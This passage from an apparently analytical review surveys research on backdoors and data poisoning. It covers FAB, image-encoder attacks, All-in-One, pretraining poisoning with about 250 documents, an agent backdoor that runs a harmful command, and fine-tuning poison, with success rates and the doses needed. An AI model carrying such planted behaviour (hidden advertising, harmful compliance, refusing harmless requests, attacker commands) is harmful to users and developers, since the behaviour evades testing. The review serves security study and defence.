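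| Behaviour and model | Before | Alpaca (general) | CodeAlpaca (code) | OpenMathInstruct (maths) | PubMedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 11.3 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 0.0 | 48.3 / 0.0 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 0.0 | 65.3 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 0.0 |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 1B | 14.2 / 13.9 | 51.5 / 10.6 | 82.8 / 32.6 | 93.0 / 19.8 | 73.6 / 8.8 |
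| Harmful compliance, Llama 3B | 3.1 / 4.4 | 55.5 / 11.0 | 89.9 / 42.7 | 94.7 / 24.2 | 92.1 / 22.5 |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama 1B | 1.8 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 25.2 / 3.1 | not tested |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 0.5 | 21.7 / 6.3 | not tested |

The advertising result is the easiest to interpret, because clean models almost never named the brand. The result for harmful requests is harder to interpret, because the clean model also complied with many of them. After training on code, the attacked 3-billion-parameter model complied with 89.9% of harmful requests and the clean one with 42.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which weakened the model's safeguards without any attacker, therefore accounts for nearly half of the attacked model's rate. The attack accounts for the other 47.2 percentage points.

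Fine-tuning on Alpaca left both advertising and refusal close to the level of a clean model. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the dataset and the planted behaviour, since Alpaca teaches the model to answer everyday questions directly. The cause may instead be that the attacker also used Alpaca in the simulation, as matching datasets gave weak results elsewhere. The harmful compliance results support the first explanation, because learning to answer every question directly doesn't conflict with answering harmful ones. The attacker simulated with Alpaca there too, yet fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance to more than 50%.

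The attack can be stronger than the main table shows. In a separate experiment, the researchers prepared a 3-billion-parameter model that was better at Galician than an ordinary instruction-tuned one, which would give people a reason to download it. The model named the brand in 1.4% of answers before fine-tuning and 92.3% after training on medical questions. In another experiment, they made the advertising depend on both fine-tuning and a keyword in the prompt. Depending on the dataset, the fine-tuned model then named the brand in 40% to 68% of answers to prompts with the keyword, and in at most 0.4% of the others. Even a tester who knew the keyword could not have found this backdoor in the released model, because it works only after fine-tuning.

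The attack is sensitive to the balance between the terms of its objective. When Gloaguen and colleagues put too little weight on benign behaviour, Phi-2 refused 95.8% of harmless requests before any fine-tuning. With somewhat more weight, it refused 5% before fine-tuning on maths and 83.4% after, which is several times the rate in the table. With too much weight, the attack weakened.

The attack also reduces some of the model's abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model prepared for harmful compliance fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on a programming test and from 68.5% to 56.4% on school maths. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the models' scores as close to the baseline on various benchmarks, which is true of some tests but not these two. A user who compared the model with the original would have reason to investigate, but one who saw only the attacker's model might not.

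All of these results come from models of at most 3 billion parameters. The researchers say they did not test larger models because simulating a fine-tune at every step takes a lot of compute.

### How much depends on the user's settings

The results in the table use settings close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software. Users often choose other settings, so Gloaguen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and repeated each advertising experiment five times on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the average percentages of answers that named the brand.

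| The user's fine-tuning | Medicine | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate cut to a fifth | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Adafactor optimiser instead of AdamW | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
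| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradual warm-up, then linear decay | 18.8 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| Gradual warm-up, then cosine decay | 17.4 | 1.1 | 11.7 |

Of the 27 results with a changed setting, only six are above 10% and eleven are below 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of FAB as "remarkably robust" to such choices. The paper lists LoRA and the learning rate among the choices FAB withstands well, but doubling the learning rate nearly eliminated the behaviour on two of the three datasets. A user who trained on code with LoRA would have had an almost clean model.

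The word is easier to defend in a narrower sense. Clean models almost never name the brand, so even a 4% rate means the attack has put advertising into one answer in 25. Repeated runs with the same settings gave similar results. The behaviour also appeared in about 12% of answers when the user applied DPO, although the attacker had simulated only supervised fine-tuning. And an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need every user to activate the behaviour, since many will keep the default settings. The evidence supports calling FAB a threat to some users, but not the paper's broader statement that the attack works in most realistic configurations, unless a success rate of a few per cent counts as working.

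The learning-rate results fit the toy illustration. Small steps may leave too much of the suppressor in place, while large ones may also wear down the tendency. The same reasoning would explain why the behaviour weakened with five times as many steps. This is only an interpretation, since nobody has located a separate suppressor and tendency inside a FAB model.

### Attacks on image models

Attacks on image models have had higher success rates, but they usually assume an attacker who knows more. The newest attack, from November 2026, targets encoders, the networks that turn a picture into features for later layers. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can't touch the user's data or training but can predict the type of task and the class to target. For example, an attacker who expects someone to build a pneumonia detector could prepare the encoder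 with public chest X-rays. The user then trains every layer, a step that destroyed Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor.

The attacker first selects a trigger that has little effect on the original encoder but works on several simulated fine-tuned versions of it. The attacker then trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, and conceals the backdoor before release. One test used ResNet-50 (a standard image network) and satellite photos in 45 classes. The attack success rate was 0.01% in the released model and 87% after clean fine-tuning. None of the four earlier attacks that Jin and colleagues tried exceeded 23% after fine-tuning; FAB reached 22.4%.

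That comparison is not entirely fair to FAB, which was designed for language models. In Jin and colleagues' version for images, the ASR was already 97% before fine-tuning, so the behaviour was never dormant. Their result shows that this adaptation works poorly, but it provides little evidence of how well FAB works on text.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the attack still works when the attacker's and the user's pictures come from different collections. For this they report the flip rate, which is stricter than ordinary ASR. It excludes pictures that truly belong to the target class, and counts a success only if the trigger changes the model's answer to that class. On slides of lymph-node tissue, where the only answers are "tumour" and "no tumour" and the attacker wants "no tumour", the latent backdoor had an ASR of 57% but a flip rate of 1.9%, so most of its apparent successes were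 not caused by the trigger.

| User's task and encoder | Poison-then-Hide, flip rate | Best earlier targeted attack, flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos, ResNet-50 | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| Satellite photos, CLIP | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Tissue slides, ResNet-50 | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Tissue slides, DINOv2 | 40.5% | 23.2% |

The advantage is large on satellite photos and modest on tissue slides, where the ResNet-50 results varied so much between runs that the ranges overlap. CLIP and DINOv2, which are larger and more general encoders, were harder to attack than ResNet-50.

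How well a backdoor works after fine-tuning seems to depend partly on how much of the real task the encoder learned during poisoning. The encoder learned the backdoor quickly, with ASR passing 90% while it still classified only about 20% of clean pictures correctly. When Jin and colleagues stopped the poisoning at different points, encoders that had learned more of the real task tended to have a higher ASR after the user's fine-tuning. They suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the task, so fine-tuning tends to preserve them. TransTroj relied on the same principle. Learning the task isn't sufficient, however, since another attack learned it fairly well, with 68% accuracy, and still reached an ASR of only 12% after fine-tuning.

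Changing the dataset can defeat the attack even when the labels stay the same. Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder with photos of house numbers, and the flip rate was 45% when the user trained on similar photos. It was 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits, although both tasks involve recognising the digits 0 to 9. The evidence on LoRA comes from a single run, which had an attack success rate of 55%. Several general-purpose detectors missed the attack, but one designed for CLIP detected and repaired all the CLIP models in the test.

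In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues claim that their attack needs no knowledge of the user's task. Like FAB, it simulates fine-tuning and optimises for the result, but it targets CLIP and also adjusts the trigger. The simulation used ImageNet, a large general photo collection. On five other datasets, the ASR was below 1% before the user's fine-tuning and above 99% after it. It stayed at 94% or more when the researchers varied the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of weights the user trained, without the collapses seen with FAB.

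That contrast is uncertain, partly because the user had only 16 pictures per class and trained with LoRA by default, so most runs changed the model little. The tests of different settings also appear to come from an easier experiment, because their default results match those of an experiment in which the attacker prepared the model on half of a dataset's classes and the user trained on the other half. The method relies on concepts such as "dog" having similar features in different datasets. The attacker may not need the user's data, but the target concept presumably still has to be one of the user's classes.

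In *BadBone*, by Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead learns a "visual prompt", a border of pixels that makes a frozen image model perform a new task. The attacker alternates between learning such a border, as the user would, and poisoning the model so that the border and the trigger together produce the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 98.7% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50. In one test, the trigger alone succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as with a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

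BadBone shows that planted behaviour can be activated without weakening a suppressor, because the model stays frozen while the user adapts it. The attacker only has to anticipate how the user will do this. This limits the attack, since the user must choose prompt learning and follow the provider's scheme for matching old labels to new ones. In one case where the attacker's stand-in data was very different from the real task, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless on ordinary pictures. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in a deployed system.

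### An attack that fine-tuning activated by accident

In all the attacks above, the attacker prepares for some kind of later training. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that this isn't always necessary. It describes an attack designed for changes that people make to a finished model without training it: quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision; pruning, which removes some of them; and merging, which combines the weights of several models. The released model behaves well, but any of these changes can bring out the planted behaviour.

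Zhan and colleagues then fine-tuned their attacked version of Llama 3.1 8B on clean data. They tested two planted behaviours: naming a brand, and answering in Chinese when a trigger phrase was present. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 1% for the first and 0% for the second.

| Steps of clean fine-tuning | Brand, WikiText | Brand, CodeAlpaca | Chinese, WikiText | Chinese, CodeAlpaca |
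|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 0% | 93% | 5% |
| 200 | 73% | 0% | 94% | 14% |
| 400 | 69% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 46% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated both behaviours within 100 steps. On CodeAlpaca, the brand never appeared, and the Chinese answers peaked at 14% before disappearing. The experiment did not include a clean model fine-tuned on the same articles for comparison, but Wikipedia text alone seems unlikely to make a model advertise a fast-food chain.

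The attack's training partly explains this. At each step, Zhan and colleagues disturbed the weights in ways that imitate quantisation, pruning and merging, and trained the disturbed models to misbehave. The released model may therefore behave well only at or near its original weights. This explanation is incomplete because fine-tuning on code also changes the weights, and noise alone did not plant any behaviour in the FAB experiments.

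The difference between the datasets may matter more. CodeAlpaca pairs requests with normal answers, so it trains the model directly against both planted behaviours, whereas WikiText contains no requests. Yet FAB's advertising appeared in 47% of Phi-2's answers after training on CodeAlpaca, so a dataset of normal answers does not reliably keep planted behaviour dormant. Zhan and colleagues leave the question of which data activates their attack to future work.

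## Can someone who only supplies pretraining text affect the finished model?

The attackers described so far controlled the weights that a user downloads. Someone who can only put pages on the web can't add a term to the loss, simulate the user's fine-tuning, or check that the attack works before the developer releases the model. The model has to learn the planted behaviour through ordinary next-token training, from a tiny share of the corpus, and then keep it while the developer fine-tunes on clean data, which happens with only some behaviours.

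### Four behaviours planted with 0.1% of the corpus

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test this from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO with clean data. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Since someone who posts text online can't know which conversation format the developer will use, the researchers used the formats of other companies' models. The poison was meant to teach each model one of four behaviours.

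| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | In all but the smallest model, leaked more than a hand-written extraction attack got from clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
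| Favouring one product, or one false claim, over its rival | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The paper's main finding is that three of the four attacks persisted, meaning they had any measurable effect after DPO. These effects varied widely in strength. The gibberish backdoor worked almost perfectly, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones.

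The failure of the third attack fits the gradient argument for when clean training damages a backdoor. The SFT and DPO data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, so clean training directly covered the kind of prompts this backdoor needed, but the data contained nothing that resembled the gibberish trigger. However, the trigger for harmful compliance still had some effect, since it often made the model's answers incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only 5% of the data in a full training run, may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might learn to do it, and the attack's failure here is only limited reassurance.

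A 0.1% share here means 100 million tokens. The researchers argue that an attacker could supply that much through Wikipedia alone. They cite an estimate that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they used, so the altered text would be a little under 0.3% of the corpus. That route has since narrowed. According to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

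The gibberish attack, however, worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or a million tokens, its effect still clearly persisted through SFT and DPO.

### Why a count can matter more than a percentage

All of those models were trained on the same amount of data. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who must supply a fixed percentage of the text has to write more for each new generation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage.

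The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard corpus for each size had about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus, again to plant a gibberish backdoor. They scored the backdoor by how much adding the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. At a rise of 50, the text is already visibly damaged.

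At every model size, the rise was over 200 with 250 documents, and the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to fill 0.1% of the largest corpus. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of data, which made little difference.

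The two-weight model helps to explain why. Suppose each poisoned document adds an amount a to the trigger's weight, and each clean document wears away a small fraction δ of whatever is there. If P poisoned documents are spread evenly among N clean ones, the weight at the end of training is about

$$w_2 \;\approx\; aP \cdot \frac{1 - e^{-\delta N}}{\delta N}$$

When δN is small, meaning that the whole run causes little forgetting, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight is about aP, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When δN is large, the weight is close to aP/(δN), which depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean documents, so the percentage matters. For example, if δN is 0.01 in the smallest run, a corpus 20 times as large with the same number of poisoned documents lowers the final weight by about 9%. If δN is 1 in the smallest run, the same increase in corpus size lowers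 the weight by about 92%.

The results therefore suggest that clean pretraining text hardly weakens this backdoor, as expected, since clean text never contains the trigger. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset some forgetting. Souly and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

The same reasoning implies that the number of poisoned documents should matter less when clean data contradict the poison. If the poison makes a false claim about a well-known fact, the corpus also contains pages that state the fact correctly, and a bigger corpus has more of them. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to override those pages.

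A second set of experiments used a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published intermediate checkpoints. The researchers resumed training from the halfway point with poison mixed in. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, however much clean text lay between them. When many poisoned examples fell in the same training step, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues think it needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. (They found that counts also dominate when the attacker poisons fine-tuning data.)

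They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) started near 100% and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run, the freshly poisoned model sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This helps the attacker because the backdoor becomes harder to discover by accident.

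### What the figure of 250 leaves open

The figure of 250 documents applies to a gibberish backdoor in base models, which Souly and colleagues did not put through realistic post-training. They did fine-tune the language-switching Pythia models to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate dropped to almost zero. But that training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to do it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues provide better evidence that a gibberish backdoor can survive ordinary SFT and DPO, although the smallest dose that worked in their study was a million tokens, more than twice the roughly 420,000 in 250 documents.

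An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues studied doing this through comments on other people's web pages, which they simulated to avoid disturbing real sites. They estimate that an attempt to comment on a random crawled page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the training data. At that rate, 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automation.

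But a page with a planted comment is a poor substitute for one of Souly and colleagues' documents, because the comments averaged under 40 words and each document contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Graf and colleagues also tested using a language model to rewrite web pages, a common way to make synthetic training data. The rewriting removed the gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about products and facts. So Souly and colleagues' backdoor may be one of the hardest to deliver, even though it needs the least text in the laboratory.

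Poisoned text can teach a language model a behaviour that appears nowhere in its training data, as Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues showed in *Winter Soldier*. They present the method as a way for dataset owners to trace who has trained on their data. It uses gradient-based optimisation to craft the text, which takes more skill than writing ordinary web pages and presumably requires a model to optimise against.

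### A backdoor in an agent

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but the attack by Hu and colleagues makes the finished agent run a harmful command, which is far more serious. Their models also went through a fuller version of the later training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. The later stages all used clean data: SFT on a mixture of general and command-line tasks, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

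One version of the attack used a rare trigger string that never appears in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other used the kind of string that occurs naturally in file paths on the intended victim's machines. In that version, the attacker needn't do anything after publishing the poisoned text, because the victim's request supplies the trigger.

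The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three training runs. The first four columns give the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command (Pass@32). The last column gives the percentage of single attempts that produced it.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After RL, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
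| Ordinary string, 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary string, 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary string, 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

With the rare string, the successes on the largest model were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, about 44% would produce at least one success in 32 tries, but the measured share (Pass@32) was only 10.5%. On those prompts, the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six. With the ordinary string, nearly all prompts were vulnerable, and about half of all attempts produced the command.

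The ordinary trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the largest model was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from those documents, so the model had learned the general pattern.

DPO and reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning used only 200 training tasks, compared with about 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3. A longer run might or might not weaken the backdoor further.

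### Why the behaviour seems to appear at SFT

In most runs, a test of the base model would have found almost nothing, but the ASR jumped after SFT on clean data. This resembles the dormant behaviour that FAB produces but probably has a different cause. The tests present each request in the developer's chat format and look for a command in the reply. A base model hasn't learned this format or the task of issuing commands, so it rarely produces the planted command even if it has learned to connect it with the trigger. SFT teaches both, and the connection then shows up in the agent's actions without any suppressor having to weaken.

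Two observations support this account. Of the three runs with the largest model and the ordinary trigger, one already had an ASR of 85% before SFT and another had 1.3%, so the average of 30.2% is far from both. When Zhang, Rando and colleagues prompted their base models in the chat formats used in the poison, they immediately got examples of prompt-copying and product preference. A low score on a base model may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt format.

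### Stated facts and imitated dialogues

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang, Rando and colleagues had done. The other stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary technical prose. On the largest model, after all the clean training, stated facts gave an ASR of 92.7% with the ordinary string and 10.5% with the rare one. Imitated dialogues gave 3.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

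Their explanation is that a dialogue teaches the model a way of responding, which SFT then replaces by training the model on many other dialogues. A stated fact instead becomes part of the model's knowledge about the world. Clean SFT teaches the model to use its knowledge when it acts, and nothing in the clean data contradicts this fact. This agrees with earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models on documents that merely asserted something, and the models later acted on it.

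The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the factual documents were also more varied, with 50 styles against 20 for the dialogues. Imitated dialogues also aren't always fragile. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used them for all four of their attacks, and the gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. Perhaps a crude behaviour like gibberish carries over from one conversation format to another more easily than an exact command does.

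The agent backdoor also needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five single runs covering all three model sizes, and the ASR was 0% in each. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model reached 1.4%. The near-constant count of 250 evidently doesn't extend to this behaviour.

It isn't clear that any fixed number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% after reinforcement learning, and the larger model only 0.8%. Dilution might explain that difference, since the larger model had 2.5 times as much data, but it can't explain why the smaller model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, where the poison was both more plentiful and a larger share of the corpus. These low-dose results come from single runs, and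 runs in the main experiment differed considerably, so the results are too noisy to support a rule about either counts or percentages.

### Do larger models keep more of the poison or less?

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the average attack success rate with stated facts rose with model size for both triggers. The effect is clearest with the ordinary string, where the largest model's lowest rate in any run (87.9%) was above the middle model's highest (83.5%). Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable.

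Graf and colleagues found the reverse. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included poison favouring one brand over a competitor, without a trigger, and then applied clean SFT. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, with 0.1% poison.

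| Model size | Increase before SFT | Increase after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five base models learned the preference about equally well, but SFT removed much more of it from the larger ones. The pattern is less clear with less poison. At 0.001%, SFT cut the increase from 3.0 points to 1.8 in the smallest model and from 11.2 to 2.3 in the largest. The largest model kept only about 20% of its increase, compared with 60% for the smallest, but the amount left was still slightly higher. With three pairs of brands and 20 test questions for each, differences of a point or two may also be due to chance.

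The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different things. Graf and colleagues divide the effect after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by the effect before it. The same calculation on Hu and colleagues' data would give more than 100% in most cases, since the attack success rate usually rose during SFT. The model sizes tested in the two papers also overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

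Differences in trigger and model size might explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Clean SFT data never contain a rare trigger string, so nothing corrects the response to it, whereas a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which SFT retrains. Larger models might also be better at learning the new way of answering. However, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted preferences without a trigger, and these survived both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. In their experiments, only prompt-copying became noticeably stronger in larger models.

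The variety of the poisoned text may also matter. Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 short examples for each pair of brands. To fill 0.1% of the corpus, each example would have had to recur on the order of 20,000 times for the largest model and perhaps a thousand times for the smallest. Neither paper tests this, but a large model that sees the same sentences so often might memorise their wording instead of forming a general preference, and SFT might then easily displace what it learned.

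The experiments also differ in how much training data they gave larger models. Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The higher ASR of their largest model could therefore partly reflect that it was trained much less relative to its size.

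### How sensitivity changes during training

A theory paper gives a reason to take that last difference seriously. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, look at how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \;\approx\; C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

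In the researchers' own pretraining runs, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the exponent a wasn't a whole number. Standard calculus suggests it should be 2, because a small amount of poison shifts the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the harm to a quarter. In these runs, both a and C drifted as training went on, and both were higher in larger models when compared at the end of a standard training budget.

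Their explanation rests on patterns that a model learns very slowly. As the training time T grows, the model's remaining error on clean text shrinks like T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows like T^γ, because longer training gives it time to affect the slow-learning directions too. At the point where the two effects balance, the exponent is

$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta + \gamma}$$

For example, if β = 2 and γ = 1, then a is 4/3, and halving the poison reduces the harm by about 60% instead of 75%. Halder and colleagues prove their main results for a much simpler model and say that the link to language models depends on assumptions that still need testing.

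The theory concerns general damage to a model, so it can't be used to determine whether backdoors last longer in larger models, but it does show why comparing models at a single point in training can be misleading. On a log-log plot, the power law is a straight line with slope a and a height set by C. If the larger model's line is both higher and steeper, the two lines will cross at some small value of ε. Poison would then damage the larger model more than the smaller one only above that value, and the crossing point would move during training.

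### Mid-training

None of the pretraining experiments with clean later stages included mid-training, a phase of training on more carefully selected data that Olmo 3 and many other recent models use before SFT. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in mid-training.

Mid-training is a long additional run on cleaner text, which could weaken poison that entered earlier. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and smaller steps do less damage to a backdoor. Poison that enters during mid-training has to pass stricter data selection, but fewer clean training steps follow it.

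Souly and colleagues have indirect evidence on whether the timing of poison matters. They took three Pythia checkpoints, from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway and almost the end, and trained each on a few batches containing only poison. At the same low learning rate, the model learned the backdoor equally fast from all three checkpoints. So a model that has already seen a lot of clean text is no harder to poison, at least with this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how well early and late poison would survive the same mid-training and SFT.

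*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) reports the closest experiment on a later phase. The researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and exceeded 55% at every model size when 90% or more were false. Beliefs often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly.

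The added corpus contained only statements about these facts, so even the lowest dose was far beyond what a web author could achieve in a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens. The results are more relevant to someone who controls the data for a small update. They also fit the idea that a false claim has to compete with true statements of the same fact. They can't confirm it because the training runs were equally long, so a higher share of false statements always meant more of them.

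## What can someone who arrives only at fine-tuning do?

People who supply fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor in a model even if its pretraining was clean. They include contractors who write example answers, annotators who judge which of two answers is better, and anyone who uploads a public dataset. Attacking during fine-tuning has advantages. Fine-tuning datasets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, as they were for Olmo 3. Their examples directly show the model how to behave, and little clean training follows that could undo their effect.

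The attacker also faces more scrutiny, because developers select fine-tuning data more carefully than web text and often know who supplied it. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but that there is much less research on the practicality of infiltration than of tampering with web pages.

### Tens of examples among thousands

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share when they poisoned SFT data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses harmful requests, to comply whenever a trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The other examples were harmless instructions. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR), which depended almost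 entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

The researchers then attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where customers upload data but never see the weights. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German when a trigger appeared, with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. This number was similar regardless of dataset size, though 90 examples made up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

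Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In each poisoned example, the request was harmful and included a trigger, and the answer was a single word of agreement. Screening the answers for harmful text would therefore miss this poison, although the requests are still suspicious. After fine-tuning, the Llama models often agreed to new harmful requests and then answered them in full, with an ASR of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to agree and then stop.

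In all these experiments, nothing in the additional clean data trained the model to ignore the trigger. Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour works much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained two of their backdoored GPT-3.5 models to answer German questions in English, 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30%.

Ordinary tests may show that something has gone wrong without revealing the attack. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama model scored 95%, one poisoned model scored 75%, and a model fine-tuned on clean data scored 50%. A developer would notice the drop but probably blame the quality of the dataset.

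### Poison at the start, at the end or spread out

Souly and colleagues also varied when the poisoned data appeared during Llama's fine-tuning. The result depended on whether the learning rate stayed constant or decreased steadily, as it does in many training runs.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Most effective | Most effective |
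| All at the end | Effective with 100 examples or more, but not with 20 | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

Putting the attacker's data last therefore helps little if the final training steps are tiny. Developers usually shuffle their data anyway, and that order suits the attacker best.

When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero, however much poison there had been. This seems to conflict with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, but the two-weight model suggests how both could be true. Suppose clean training removes 60% of the trigger's weight over the whole run. Poison that all came first keeps 40% of its effect, which may be too little to change the model's answer. Poison spread evenly keeps about 65%, because much of it arrives late. The attacker then needs only about 1.5 times as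 many poisoned examples as without forgetting, a small increase that could easily go unnoticed in these experiments.

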